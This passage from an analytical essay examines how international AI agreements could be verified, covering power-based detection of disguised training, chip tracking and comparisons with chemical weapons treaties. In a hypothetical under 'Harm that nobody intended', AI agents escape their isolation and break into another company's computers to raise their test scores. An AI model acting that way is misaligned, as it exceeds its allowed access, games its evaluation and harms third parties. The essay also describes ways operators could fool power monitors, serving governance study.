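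Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. The most successful disguise mixed small updates to only a fraction of the parameters into ordinary use of the model. Software trained on the other three disguises detected this one only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. When they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update, the detection rate rose to at least 98 per cent.

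A verifier may not think of every disguise in advance. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this problem by recording a chip's supply current during its declared work and flagging anything that looks different. Like the general purpose criterion, this method doesn't require a list of forbidden activities, because everything is suspect unless it fits what the operator is allowed to do. On one chip running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

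At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is based on a single alarm, so it is unreliable, and a verifier could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors together. The initial recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the supposedly innocent work, the monitor can end up treating training as normal. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether, and its results on declared work did not reveal the problem.

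A single meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install. The chips in a large training run typically calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the five-minute samples that contained no main training run. Their best disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but a full day of observation still exposed 87 per cent of the runs. In a small experiment, the disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well.

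Those results depend on simulated power data, because companies keep measurements from real facilities secret. The meter also infers training from a rhythm in the power data, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that some lawful inference has a similar rhythm. The bigger limit for a ban on purposes is that a model for designing vaccines and one for designing toxins could produce the same power trace. A meter can expose a false declaration, but if a facility truthfully declares that it is training a model, the meter can't show what the model is for.

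### What the main proposals assume

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early and influential account of how to verify limits on AI training. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could collect thousands of chips unnoticed. The scheme assumes that dangerous training needs large numbers of AI chips, so it would miss specialised models that need little compute, such as the drug-discovery model.

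Wasil and colleagues looked at five existing security agreements for lessons about AI. They concluded that any AI agreement would probably need strong verification, and expected governments to accept more openness the more dangerous they thought AI was. That expectation may be too hopeful, because in Coe and Vaynman's model a more decisive weapon also makes cheating more tempting, so verification has to improve just to keep an agreement stable.

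In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They assumed that the agreement had strong political support and that violators would have a state's resources. They considered three goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips were not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that evaluation results belonged to the right model. They acknowledged that training compute was a proxy, chosen because the field did not understand AI safety well enough to specify a better target.

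One of their more practical ideas is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to join a large training run efficiently. Nobody would need to read the operator's code. Inspectors could also start counting chips and installing cameras now, if governments let them in, but most of the methods need years of research first.

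The fullest plan is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A verifier would have to establish four things:

- the operator really did the work it declared
- that work complied with the rules
- declared data centres did no other large-scale work
- there were no large undeclared data centres

A violator would look for the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the others would add little. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

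The plan proposed by Baker and colleagues covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. It also requires rules about measurable properties of models, data and code. Purpose is not such a property, although a ban on training large models with weapons data would come close to a rule about purpose. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. They add that verifying a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its political aim.

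Even for large-scale work, a small accounting error could hide a lot. Suppose a state declares 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the computing time. The remaining 5 per cent is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which in a year could perform:

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the European Union's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. Repairs and failed jobs could also explain the missing time. To rule out the worse explanation, inspectors would need very accurate sensors or other evidence.

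Whistleblowers and interviews are the most likely of the six to reveal a purpose, as defectors did in the Soviet case. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A large training run needs many staff, but a few people could misuse an existing model.

### Are chemical weapons themselves dual-use?

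Al Ramiah and colleagues present the OPCW as a precedent for controlling compute. They write that chemical weapons "themselves are not dual-use", although many of their precursors and factories are. This is true by definition under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a chemical held lawfully is not a chemical weapon, and it also fairly describes a shell full of nerve gas. But many substances that armies have used as weapons, including chlorine and phosgene, are dual-use.

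The claim makes the chemical convention look like a ban on recognisable objects, with controls on their ingredients. An AI treaty that copied that design would ban certain models and ration chips. But a general-purpose model is more like chlorine than a nerve-gas shell, because most people use it for lawful reasons.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan does not depend on this claim. It would stop all training above a compute threshold, whatever its purpose. They argue that controls on chips can take effect before a dangerous model exists, while rules on end use take effect later. But the chemical convention supports their case less than they suggest. It sets no limit on how much phosgene industry may make for permitted purposes. Its nearest equivalent to a compute cap is the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, which was acceptable partly because those chemicals have few civilian uses.

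They also describe the OPCW's system as making it difficult to keep programmes hidden, but Syria's hidden weapons are evidence against this. They recommend challenge inspections for AI, although states have been reluctant to request them for chemical weapons.

### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

Anyone with access to a model's files can easily copy them. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. OPCW inspectors could count shells and watch workers destroy them, but an inspector who watched an engineer delete a model would not know whether another copy existed. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping models inside closely monitored data centres with strong security. That could work for a model that has never left the data centre, but not for one that its developer has already published.

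Quantity is also much less informative for AI than for chemicals. Four hundred tonnes of chlorine at a small waterworks needs an explanation, but a million copies of a model may be doing harmless work, such as answering questions about tax, and one copy may be enough for a weapons project. Inspectors could learn more from the type of model. If somebody had trained it further on recipes for nerve agents and removed its refusals, inspectors would have good reason to ask why. A safety team might have done this to measure how dangerous the model could become, which is a protective purpose.

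Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and users can extend its abilities later with more training or new tools. A government might honestly declare a harmless model in January and have a dangerous one by June without exceeding any threshold for new training runs. The treaty would therefore have to require continued testing and reporting. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover such later work and the use of finished models, but a verifier would need to know where every copy was to monitor all use.

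The results of those tests would not stay valid for long. A chemist's measurement of phosgene's toxicity remains useful for decades, but an evaluation applies to one version of a model with particular tools and instructions. If somebody finds a better way to use the model, the old result will understate what it can do.

More efficient methods and better chips also make it easier to reach any given level of capability. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot hold back a given capability indefinitely, but it could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. This aim is more limited than that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a class of weapons permanently.

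### What AI could make easier to verify

Advanced AI chips should be easier to track than toxic chemicals, because only a few firms can manufacture them, while thousands of companies handle toxic chemicals. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give each advanced chip an identity number and record every change of owner in an international registry. Tracking would still be difficult, because factories make millions of AI chips a year and smugglers can carry them easily. Governments would also have to find the chips already in use.

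Computing also leaves records that an inspector can test. The inspector could take a saved copy of a half-trained model, run the next short stretch of training on the declared data and compare the result with the developer's next saved copy. A chemical inspector has no comparable way to repeat a past production run. But the inspector's result may differ slightly from the developer's copy for innocent technical reasons, and both governments would have to trust the computers that ran the test.

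Some of the technology could also protect secrets better than a human inspector can. In one version of confidential computing, two parties send encrypted information to a secure chip and agree which program may read it. One might supply a secret model and the other a secret test. The chip runs the program, releases only the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", and adds a digital signature to show that nobody changed the program. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. If the security held, this would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors learn military secrets while checking for violations. But Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break into current versions.

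An AI reviewer could perhaps work inside such a system, reading millions of usage records and reporting only suspected violations. Inspectors would learn more about purpose this way than they could from power meters. But the reviewer would have to infer intentions from what users wrote, and a user who lied about a project might fool it. Both governments would also have to trust the reviewer, and neither could if it suspected the other of having trained it.

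### Harm that nobody intended

A ban on purposes does not cover harm that nobody intended. Suppose a company is testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The company believes it has cut the agents off from the internet, but they get online and break into another company's computers to find information that would raise their test scores.

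The company's purpose is to measure a dangerous capability, and a treaty modelled on the weapons conventions would almost certainly permit that as protective work. Treating the agents' own goals as the forbidden purpose would be hard to justify, because the conventions concern the intentions of states and the people who act for them. An inspector who read every instruction from the company's staff might find no plan to attack anyone.

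The biological convention has the same gap. Compound 19 violated it because the Soviet Union was making biological weapons there, not because a missing filter caused a leak. The same leak from a real vaccine laboratory could still have killed people without breaching Article I.

Rules on conduct could cover such accidents. A treaty could require developers to isolate powerful agents during tests, limit their access to the internet, keep logs and report escapes. Inspectors could check all of these without knowing why the company was running the test. These rules would fit Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion to restrict behaviour instead of capabilities for technologies like AI. The rules would not prevent every accident, since a developer may wrongly believe that its agents are isolated. But a company that failed to isolate them properly would have broken a rule, even if its intentions were good.

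### Purposes, capabilities or both?

The main argument for banning purposes is that the ban would cover models nobody has invented yet, and the small drug-discovery model that compute thresholds miss, without restricting useful research. Critics can reply that the Soviet Union joined a ban of this kind and built an enormous secret programme. Supporters can answer that the ban still mattered because it gave other governments grounds to object once the evidence came out. This is a reasonable defence of having the ban, but objecting afterwards offers little protection if the harm is quick and irreversible.

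Capability limits are easier to check than bans on purpose, and they apply to careless developers as well as hostile ones. They could also stop a dangerous model before anyone can copy it. Opponents object that a compute limit would block medical research along with weapons work and would miss small specialised systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that compute is an indirect measure of risk but argue that it is objective and available early, whereas tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. Their case is strongest if the danger comes from a few very large training runs. If efficient methods soon let many people train comparable models on fewer chips, the limit will have to become more intrusive or lose its effect.

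A combined treaty would ban certain purposes at every scale, use thresholds to decide who must make declarations and admit inspectors, and impose safety duties on the most capable systems whatever their use. This is close to the chemical convention's design, with the safety duties added. An undeclared training run above the threshold would violate the treaty, whatever the model was for.

Supporters of strict limits might rightly object that this still allows the dangerous model to exist, and that declaring it does not prevent theft or accidents. A combined treaty might therefore also need a temporary ban on training for which nobody can yet show adequate safeguards. Supporters of a purpose ban might worry that governments would apply the law only to models above the thresholds, as some national laws could apply only to chemicals on the schedules. Negotiators could reduce that risk by stating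 in the treaty that a model below every threshold is still illegal if its holder keeps it for a forbidden purpose.

The combination seems the best of the three, but much would depend on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then a focused investigation and, if necessary, a temporary pause in the data centre's work. Negotiators would have to agree in advance how much computing time an operator may leave unexplained before each step. Otherwise, any unexplained computing time could lead to a dispute about the operator's intentions.
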